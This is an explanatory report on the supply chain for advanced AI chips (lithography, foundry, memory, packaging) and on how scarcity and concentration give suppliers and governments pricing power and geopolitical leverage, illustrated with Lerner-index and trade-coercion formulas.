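# Scarce AI Chips and Strategic Leverage: When a Supplier Has No Close Substitute

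## How advanced AI chips are made and who supplies them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. Chatbots, image generators and AI agents depend on these chips both in development and in use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that collects data on the AI industry, counts roughly 20 million of them shipped by the end of 2025. The leaders of most major AI companies have still said publicly that they want more than they can get.

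A few firms in a few countries control the making of advanced AI chips, and that has drawn in governments. The seller of a scarce good can charge a high price for it. Sometimes the seller, or a government with authority over the seller, can also threaten to cut supply, or promise to continue it, to make a buyer do something it would otherwise refuse. This ability is called leverage, and its strength depends on what the buyer could use instead and how soon, which in turn depends on how the chips are made.

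### Training and inference

AI companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or longer. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or carry out one step of an agent's task.

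Training is usually limited by how fast a chip can do arithmetic, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. During inference, the chip often sits idle while it waits for data.

### From design to data centre

An advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's B200, which the company released in 2024 as part of its Blackwell generation, starts as a set of files describing the physical layout of its circuits. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and designers such as Nvidia and AMD, both based in California, have tens of thousands of employees.

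Nvidia designs its own chips, but some of its rivals split the work with other companies. Google sets the high-level architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025). Epoch AI notes that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, gets help from Marvell and Alchip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026 that Broadcom had also started shipping a first chip for OpenAI.

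**Lithography.** The design files go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits in layers on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 mm across. Lithography prints each layer's pattern by projecting light onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

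**Foundry.** ASML sells its machines to chipmakers. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it hires a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For nearly every leading accelerator, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The foundry produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Some dies on every wafer are defective, and a fab with a poor yield, the proportion of dies that work, gets fewer usable chips from the same machines. Huawei is the large exception to TSMC's dominance. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

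**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps the die steadily supplied with data. It is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the die. Three companies make nearly all of it (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States). HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive said the gap between demand and supply was the most significant the company had experienced in the executive's 25 years in the industry. The same three firms supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand raised the price of that memory too in 2025.

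**Packaging.** TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to mount the dies and HBM stacks on a common base, so that data can pass between them quickly. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, but the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses rise from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, a nearly fivefold increase.

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory, not logic dies, were holding back AI chip production in 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The conclusion is reasonable, because a chip designer short of logic dies can try to outbid the phone makers and other customers who take the remaining 88%. Almost all the other buyers of packaging and HBM are AI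 chip designers too, so more supply has to come from new factories. Even when a factory has room, production is slow. The dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before.

**Networking.** Training runs need very fast connections so that thousands of accelerators can work as one machine. Nvidia sells its own networking equipment along with its GPUs. Broadcom is the other big American supplier. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports $16.7 billion for Broadcom's AI chip business in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, including both custom accelerators and networking. Custom accelerators have made up 65–70% of that business, according to You et al., who cite Broadcom's management. That leaves roughly a third for networking.

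**Data centre.** Nvidia often sells through server makers, whose machines then go into data centres. The biggest customers are the "hyperscalers", the firms with the largest data-centre fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all of them American. Epoch AI finds that they account for around half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. They also own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

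AI developers often use chips that another company bought. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. A developer can therefore lose access to chips if either the chip seller or the cloud company decides to stop supplying them.

### Counting chips: the H100-equivalent

Twenty million chips is not a very informative number, because the chips differ so much. Analysts therefore convert everything into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, does the conversion like this:

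H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. AI developers now commonly use 8-bit numbers because chips can process them faster than longer ones. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Based on the sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and its H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15.

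Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totalled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips sold was about the same, but this is a coincidence, since many were weaker than an H100 and many were stronger. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1, held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that the record size has since doubled about every seven months.

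The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. It leaves out how much memory the chip has, how fast the chip can read it, and how good the software is, including CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. For example, the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, but Epoch AI's table lists it as exactly one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is approximate and works best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

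A country's total in H100-equivalents, which measures arithmetic capacity, is a fair guide to what it could train but a poor guide to how many users it could serve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the growth of arithmetic capacity with an index that also includes memory and the connections between chips. Over the year, arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

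### Who designs the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, though they made up only about half of the chips by number. Google came second, with TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, or about a fifth of the total sold. Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, each equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, or around 8% of the total. AMD and Huawei supplied most of the rest.

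These shares are almost a year old, and there are signs that they have shifted since. Epoch AI researcher Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third fiscal quarter of 2026. Their combined computing capacity, equivalent to two million H100s, was double the previous quarter's figure and about half of all the TPU capacity that existed at the end of 2025. Nvidia's output has been growing too, so it is hard to say how much ground Google has gained. Google has also stopped confining TPUs to its own data centres. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them for rent (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

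### How concentrated each step is

Economists and competition authorities often summarise a market's structure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. US authorities call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800.

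The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. In packaging, TSMC has about 90% of the market, which gives an index of 8,100 (90²). Akimitsu leaves out the remaining 10%, in effect assuming that it is spread over many tiny firms, but a single firm holding all of it would add only 100 points. For HBM, the index is 4,174, and the largest firm has about 57% of the market. Shares of 22% and 21% for the other two firms would give exactly that total (3,249 + 484 + 441).

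| Step | Leading suppliers | Home country | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | about 10,000 |

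The supply chain becomes much more concentrated from the cloud back to the machines that make the chips. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators, only an estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of them. That is well above Epoch AI's figure of 66% for Nvidia, probably because counts of chip sales can miss the chips Google and Amazon make for their own use.

These numbers call for caution because a high HHI does not prove that a firm has power over its customers, since that depends on what else they could buy. Akimitsu acknowledges this, but answers that each of these layers is a single step for which users have no substitute. That is hard to dispute for EUV machines, but it needs an argument for accelerators, which at least five companies design.

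The other reason is that the index treats each firm separately, while governments set export rules. The three biggest cloud firms are all American and together hold 63% of the market. Counting them as one supplier would raise the cloud index from 1,410, which looks fairly competitive, to at least 63² = 3,969.

### US export controls since 2022

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Washington tightened the rules in 2023, and from early 2024 Nvidia sold China the much slower H20 instead. In April 2025 the government extended the controls to the H20, which halted Nvidia's official exports, but it partly relaxed them later that year. The question then became whether Nvidia could sell China the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation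 as the H100. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, lists the H200 as approved for export to China and the B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, as not approved. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that, as a condition of approval, exporters must show that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. In April 2026 Nvidia was still preparing to ship the H200. A rule of November 2026 concerns remote access to chips. The United States and several allies also control exports of EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, all of which China struggles to produce itself.

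## When scarcity gives a seller market power

AI chips are scarce and few companies make them, but neither fact proves that a seller can choose its price. A good is scarce when buyers want more at the going price than sellers can supply, and when supply cannot grow quickly. A market is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales, and the HHI measures this concentration. A seller has market power when it can profitably keep its price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

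Even when a bad harvest makes wheat scarce, no single farmer has market power. The price might double, and every farmer with grain to sell would do well. But a farmer who asks for 5% more than the going price sells nothing, because thousands of others offer the same grain. Nor would one farmer move the price by withholding a whole crop.

A monopoly on something people don't much need gives the seller little market power. Suppose one company holds the patent on a banana slicer. Its market has the maximum Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 10,000. But if the company charges much more than the slicer costs to make, people will cut their bananas with a knife.

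AI chips are scarce and a few companies supply most of them, so a high price could come from a shortage, market power, or both. The difference matters because market power can keep prices high even after supply catches up with demand.

### The Lerner index

The usual measure of market power is the Lerner index, the share of the price that lies above marginal cost:

L = (P − MC) / P

Here P is the price and MC is marginal cost. A seller that charges marginal cost scores 0, and one whose marginal cost is tiny compared with its price scores close to 1.

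The index depends on how buyers react to a price rise. Let e be the elasticity of the demand facing the seller, meaning the percentage change in its sales when it raises its price by 1%. To sell one more unit, the seller has to lower its price a little on all its units, so the extra revenue is only P(1 − 1/|e|). A seller that wants the most profit expands until this extra revenue equals marginal cost. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

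L = 1/|e|

If a 1% price rise reduces the seller's sales by 2%, then L, the markup as a share of the price, is 0.5. The maker of banana slicers faces a large price elasticity of demand, |e|, so its L is small.

For the wheat farmer, |e| is practically infinite and 1/|e| is practically zero, even though the grain sells for far more than it cost to grow. The formula assumes that a seller can always produce one more unit, but the farmer cannot do that until next year. The gap between the price and the growing cost is a scarcity rent, income from owning something in short supply, and a good harvest would eliminate it.

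### A dominant firm with smaller rivals

Nvidia is neither a monopolist nor one farmer among thousands. The textbook model for a market like this has one dominant firm that sets the price, and smaller rivals that take the price as given and sell as much as is worth their while. The dominant firm gets whatever demand is left:

Qd = D(P) − S(P)

Qd is the dominant firm's sales, D(P) is total demand at price P, and S(P) is what the rivals supply at that price. When the dominant firm raises its price, it loses sales in two ways, because some buyers buy less and the rivals sell more. Differentiating the equation with respect to P and multiplying by P/Qd turns both losses into elasticities:

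|e| = (|eD| + sf × ef) / sd

In this formula, eD is the elasticity of total demand, ef is the percentage by which the rivals raise their output when the price rises by 1%, and sd and sf are the market shares of the dominant firm and its rivals.

In this example, sd = 0.65, close to Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity, and |eD| = 1. The elasticities are illustrative rather than estimated. If the rivals can hardly expand, with ef = 0.2, then |e| = (1 + 0.35 × 0.2)/0.65, or about 1.65, and L is about 0.61. If they can expand easily, with ef = 4, then |e| is about 3.69 and L falls to about 0.27.

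| Rivals' supply elasticity (ef) | Elasticity facing the dominant firm | Lerner index | Price rise if the dominant firm withholds 10% of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 3.69 | 0.27 | 2.7% |

The last column shows the contrast with the farmer, who could withhold an entire crop without changing the price. The dominant firm has the same market share in every row, but its markup falls by more than half when its rivals can expand.

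In the short run Nvidia's rivals probably cannot expand much in response to a higher price, because they need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging from the same few suppliers. Broadcom did double its TPU shipments in a single quarter of 2026, but it must have reserved the capacity well in advance. Over several years new factories make ef larger, and buyers are already placing orders with that in mind. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of AI hardware, measured contracts for data-centre capacity by power. By July 2026 OpenAI had contracted for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 gigawatts of other chips, and Anthropic for 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 of other chips, though most of that capacity did not exist yet.

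Nvidia can also affect how fast its rivals expand. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, Manufacturing Dive reported. They reached $390 billion a quarter later, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

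A memory stack reserved for Nvidia cannot go into an AMD chip, so these contracts could keep ef low for years. But they also give suppliers a reason to build factories. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) lists plans by Nvidia and six manufacturing partners to expand production. If the new factories produce more than Nvidia has reserved, its rivals could get more components than they would have without the contracts.

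### How scarce AI chips are in late 2026

Chips are scarce even though supply is growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the industry installed 2.7 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, and the world total tripled over the year. But OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster. Epoch AI judged in May that total supply probably could not keep pace with the two companies, and that they were the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices since the start of the year.

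Rental prices are useful evidence because they can change daily, while a purchase contract may fix a price for years. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones come out. The H100 came out in 2022, but its rental price on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026. *AI Chip Shortage Makes Even Nvidia's Old H100 Scarce* (Jeong, 2026) attributed the rise to companies that could not get enough of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nebius, a cloud company, then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17–21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). By late November, a B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent and a B300 cost $10.85, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

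These prices are less precise than they look. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower number is barely above Ornn's August price, so the September jump may have been brief, or the two indices may cover different deals. Ornn's B200 price was $6.75 in September, but comparing that with the November figure would also mix two measures. A four-year-old chip has clearly not lost value in the way old chips usually do, but how much prices have risen since the summer is much less certain.

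The evidence on memory is stronger. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. The company considers its high-bandwidth memory and its ordinary working memory (DRAM) effectively sold out for the next three years, according to *Demand Is Twice Supply* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese report of the call. A new customer who wants a large supply may therefore have to wait years. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

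SK Hynix has an interest in making demand look strong, but its customers have backed their orders with money. Fourteen have signed long-term contracts, typically for five years and with deposits, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some customers are also moving from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight, which management said lets them get more stacks, and so build more accelerators, from a limited supply of memory.

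Nvidia's Kress said in August that supply would fall short of demand at least through the fiscal year ending in early 2028. The company forecast 70% revenue growth for that year and said that limited supply kept the forecast from being higher, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. In November, Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75%.

Chips may not stay the scarcest part of a data centre. Air Street Press argues that the constraint has spread to power, land, cooling and permits. Its July count of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems included about 100,000 GPUs in operation, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million in announced projects. The count does not show that finished chips are idle, because most of the announced ones may not have been made yet. But if power becomes the tighter limit, a buyer that has chips but no electricity to run them will gain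 little from buying more.

### Nvidia's gross margin

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, divided by revenue. It would be a mistake to treat it as the Lerner index, which it closely resembles, and infer an |e| of about 1.34.

Nvidia's gross margin is an average over everything it sold in the quarter, including networking equipment and gaming chips, while the Lerner index depends on the cost of one more unit. When memory prices are rising and suppliers are at capacity, the next accelerator costs more to make than the average one did, so gross margin overstates the index. Gross margin can also understate the index, because the cost of goods sold may include fixed costs that would not rise with one more chip.

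A bigger problem is that the margin mixes market power with scarcity rent. A seller that could make as many chips as it liked would stop expanding when the extra revenue from one more chip fell to marginal cost. Nvidia has to stop earlier, when its suppliers run out of components. If λ is the extra profit that one more unit of capacity would bring, the pricing condition becomes:

(P − MC) / P = 1/|e| + λ/P

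The first term on the right is market power and the second is scarcity. For the wheat farmer, the whole gap between price and growing cost comes from scarcity. Nvidia's accounts give only a rough estimate of the left-hand side, and they cannot show how much of it comes from each term.

The margin does not track the shortage either. It was 73.4% a year earlier, and Nvidia expects only 71–72% in the next quarter, even though its finance chief describes the shortage as lasting. A shortage can raise a seller's costs as well as its prices, and Morningstar attributes the decline to the sharp rise in memory prices.

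### Who collects the scarcity rent

The extra money that buyers pay in a shortage goes to whoever owns the scarcest input and is free to raise its price. In late 2026, a large part of it is going to memory makers. SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80%. The company cannot have quadrupled its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a more expensive mix of products. Nvidia's operating margin, calculated from its reported results, was about 67%.

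Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71.5%. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that drop is worth about $4 billion in a single quarter. Not all of that money goes to memory makers, but memory is the main reason for the drop. Nvidia is trying to recover some of it from its customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

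Companies that already own chips also collect rent. A cloud company that bought an H100 in 2023 has long since paid for it. Renting it out around the clock for a year at September's price instead of August's, a difference of $0.59 an hour, would bring in about $5,200 more, none of which would go to Nvidia. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium, according to Epoch AI.

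SK Hynix's 80% margin could reflect market power or a scarcity rent, the extra profit that even a seller without market power earns when supply is short. Memory prices have long collapsed whenever supply caught up with demand, which fits a scarcity rent. But only three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, describes the old boom-and-bust cycle as giving way, at least for now, to long-term agreements with major customers.

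### Choosing who gets the chips

SK Hynix has twice as many orders as it can fill. Its long-term contracts keep prices within an agreed range, so prices don't rise enough to bring demand in line with supply, and the company also has to decide whose orders to accept. Economists call this rationing, and it gives a seller a kind of power that does not show in the price.

Suppose a seller has 100 chips that cost $10,000 each to make. Buyers want 200 of them at a price of $30,000 and exactly 100 at $50,000. If the seller charges $50,000, everyone willing to pay that price gets a chip, and the seller's margin is 80% of the price. If it charges $30,000, it can choose which buyers get a chip for $20,000 less than the market-clearing price, even though its lower margin of 67% makes it look less powerful.

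The seller has given up $2 million to be in this position. In return, it can turn away any single customer at no cost, because someone else in the queue will pay the same $30,000. The customer it turns away loses a $20,000 discount and may not find a chip elsewhere. In the wheat market, a farmer who refuses to sell to a miller does the miller no harm, because the miller can buy the same grain from another farmer at the same price.

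A company might hold its price down for ordinary commercial reasons. It may want to keep customers from investing in a rival's chips, stay out of trouble with competition authorities, or avoid depending on a few huge buyers. Nvidia has a particular reason to avoid that dependence, since some of its largest customers, such as Google and Amazon, design their own accelerators.

Nvidia's sales have shifted towards customers other than hyperscalers. Its data-centre revenue in the October quarter was $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and governments' AI projects. Revenue from the second group had almost tripled in a year, while hyperscaler revenue had risen by about 70%, calculated from the reported growth rates. The shift could mean that Nvidia was favouring customers that have no chips of their own, or that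 smaller cloud companies had ordered more. Sales figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they leave out the orders that Nvidia turned down.

A seller can refuse customers without losing sales only while demand exceeds supply. Nvidia expects its shortage to last into at least early 2028, and SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, so both companies could be choosing among their customers for years.

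## When market power becomes leverage over a buyer

A seller with market power can charge a high price. A seller with leverage can also get the buyer to promise not to buy from a rival, transfer technology or, if the buyer is a government, change a policy. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) complain that other economists too often treat the ability to charge a markup as the only kind of economic power.

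A seller gives up some leverage over a buyer when it raises its price, and can gain some by offering a discount. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $50,000 for a chip, given what else is on the market. If the seller charges $50,000, the buyer gains nothing from the deal and loses nothing if the seller walks away, so threatening to walk away gives the seller no leverage. If the seller charges $30,000, the buyer would lose $20,000 on every chip it failed to get, so it would accept any demand that cost it less than that.

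### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain influence over its neighbours. Countries trade voluntarily because both expect to gain, but Hirschman argued that one side can gain more than the other, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*. The side that gains less can stop trading more easily, which gives it a hold over the other. Hirschman devised what became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how much countries depended on a few trading partners, not how much of a market a few companies held.

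Concentration is only a rough guide to dependence. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) directly estimates the losses from a break in trade. It simulates a break between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies and lets buyers and sellers look for other partners. In the median pair, one country loses a share of its economic activity more than four times as large as the other's. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. Much of this imbalance comes from size, since the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

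A country can also gain power from its position in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks in which most connections run through a few hubs. They found that a government with authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it (what they call the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage.

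Even when a country owns the hub, its government can use it as leverage only if laws and institutions let it give orders to the hub's operators. To show this, Farrell and Newman compared the internet with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' messages about international payments. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT's users and cut them off. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for making them cut other countries out.

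The chip supply chain also has hubs, such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, and export control law lets governments cut off these companies' customers. A chokepoint is a step in the chain that one or a few parties control and that has no close substitute. A company at a chokepoint and the government that regulates it can have different goals. For example, Nvidia has wanted to keep selling to China, but the US government has repeatedly restricted what it may sell there.

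### The buyer's decision

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, built a mathematical model of how a powerful country, which they call a hegemon, makes demands on foreign companies and governments. The hegemon cannot give these targets legal orders, so they have to find it worthwhile to comply:

value of complying ≥ value of refusing

The target accepts the hegemon's demands only if the benefits of continued access, minus what it loses by complying, are at least as great as what it could achieve by refusing. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore the gap between the full benefits of access and what the target could achieve by refusing.

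In the main version of this model, the hegemon creates the gap by coordinating several suppliers. A buyer that cheats one supplier loses access to all of them, so the suppliers can trust buyers with larger orders than they otherwise would. The buyer benefits from that trust, and the hegemon demands something in return. A plain threat to cut off an input appears only in an extension of the model.

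*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) centers on the threat to cut off supply, which fits AI chips better. A buyer that refuses the hegemon's demand loses the inputs the hegemon controls and rearranges its purchases as well as it can. How much worse off this leaves the buyer limits what the hegemon can demand.

### How much a cut-off costs the buyer

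Suppose a country imports AI chips from several suppliers, and a share w of its spending on them goes to suppliers that one hegemon controls. If the hegemon withdraws those chips, the price index of the basket, meaning the cost of getting the same benefit from imported chips, rises by the factor

F = (1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a buyer replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. With s = 3, a chip that becomes 1% cheaper relative to another gains about 3% in relative sales.

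The formula assumes that s is the same at every price, a standard assumption in trade economics. The price index P, raised to the power 1 − s, is then a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's share of the sum equals its share of the buyer's spending. A withdrawal removes the hegemon's terms and leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum. Hence (P after / P before)^(1 − s) = 1 − w, and rearranging gives F. The calculation works only if s is above 1, because at 1 or below the buyer needs every supplier.

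| Share the hegemon controls (w) | F if s = 1.78 | F if s = 3 | F if s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 85% | 11.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 46.6 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

In this calculation, the buyer's costs rise even though the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices. This happens because the buyer has to replace what it lost with larger amounts of products it used to buy only in small quantities, and those products are imperfect substitutes.

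A small alternative supplier can greatly reduce the hegemon's power. With s = 3, a fall in the hegemon's share from 95% to 85% lowers F from 4.5 to 2.6, a bigger drop than a fall from 85% to 50% causes. This is because the buyer must rely on the alternative suppliers after a cut-off, and their share has tripled from 5% to 15%.

Clayton and colleagues make the stronger claim that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a hegemon's coercion. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014, connected it to Chinese ones, and then suffered less from the financial sanctions after 2022 than it might have. But Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India, as they note, so its payment system probably wasn't the only reason. The formula is also less reassuring if s is low, since a buyer whose chips effectively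 cost 2.6 times as much is still in serious trouble.

The results depend heavily on s, and the values in the table are not estimates for AI chips. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services, including AI chips. The middle column is only an illustration. Estimating s from current chip sales would be hard because, in a shortage, a buyer's purchases partly reflect what it could get rather than what it would have chosen. The model also describes the medium run, after buyers have had time to adjust. In the first months after a cut-off, s is probably lower and the loss larger.

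The formula shows how much more leverage a government can have than a company. A buyer cut off by Nvidia can turn to its rivals, but most of those rivals would be unavailable to a buyer cut off by the United States. Nvidia's chips provide about 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, while Nvidia, Google and Amazon together provide about 94%. If these figures stand in for w, and s is 3, losing Nvidia alone raises the cost of chips by a factor of 1.7, and losing all three raises it by a factor of about 4. Shares of capacity are a rough substitute for shares of a particular country's spending, but the difference is large.

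A country's own production limits the damage. Clayton and colleagues' full formula includes this through a separate elasticity between domestic and imported goods. If a country spends half its chip budget at home and that elasticity is 3, losing every imported chip multiplies its costs by only 1.4, whereas a country that makes no chips would have none left to buy.

The loss also depends on a, the share of the buyer's spending that goes to chips. In the simplest version of the model, total costs rise by the factor F^a. If F is 2.6, total costs rise by about 1% for a bank that spends 1% of its budget on AI chips, and by about 77% for an AI developer that spends 60%. In the model, each 1% rise in costs lowers the remaining profit by about 4%, so the bank would lose just under 4% of its profit and the developer about 90%.

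This version assumes that a company can replace chips fairly easily with other kinds of spending. That may be true of the bank, but an AI developer can't make up for missing chips by renting more office space. When other inputs are poor replacements, a cut-off can do far more damage than one would expect from the share of spending that goes to chips.

All these calculations assume that the remaining suppliers can deliver as much as the buyer wants at current prices. Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume instead that prices are fixed in the short run and that no supplier can sell more than it sold before. Who gets what then depends on capacity, not on the elasticity between suppliers of the same input. Their model covers 50 broad industries and gives no estimate for AI chips. But its assumption about capacity is closer to the market of late 2026, when SK Hynix had effectively sold out of high-bandwidth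 memory and Nvidia could not meet demand.

### What makes a threat work

A buyer with a lot to lose may still refuse a demand if it thinks the seller is bluffing or will cut it off whether or not it complies.

Let H be the harm that a cut-off would do to the buyer, and C the cost of meeting the demand. If the buyer refuses, the seller cuts supply with probability x. If it complies, it loses its supply anyway with probability y. Refusing costs the buyer xH on average, and complying costs C + yH, so the buyer complies if

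C < (x − y) × H

Suppose a cut-off would cost an AI company $10 billion, and the company thinks it has an 80% chance of losing its chips if it refuses a supplier's demand and a 10% chance if it complies. Complying lowers its expected loss from $8 billion to $1 billion, so it should accept any demand that costs less than $7 billion. The supplier's leverage therefore depends on a large loss from a cut-off, a high chance of one if the buyer refuses, a low chance if it complies, and a demand that costs less than the expected loss it avoids.

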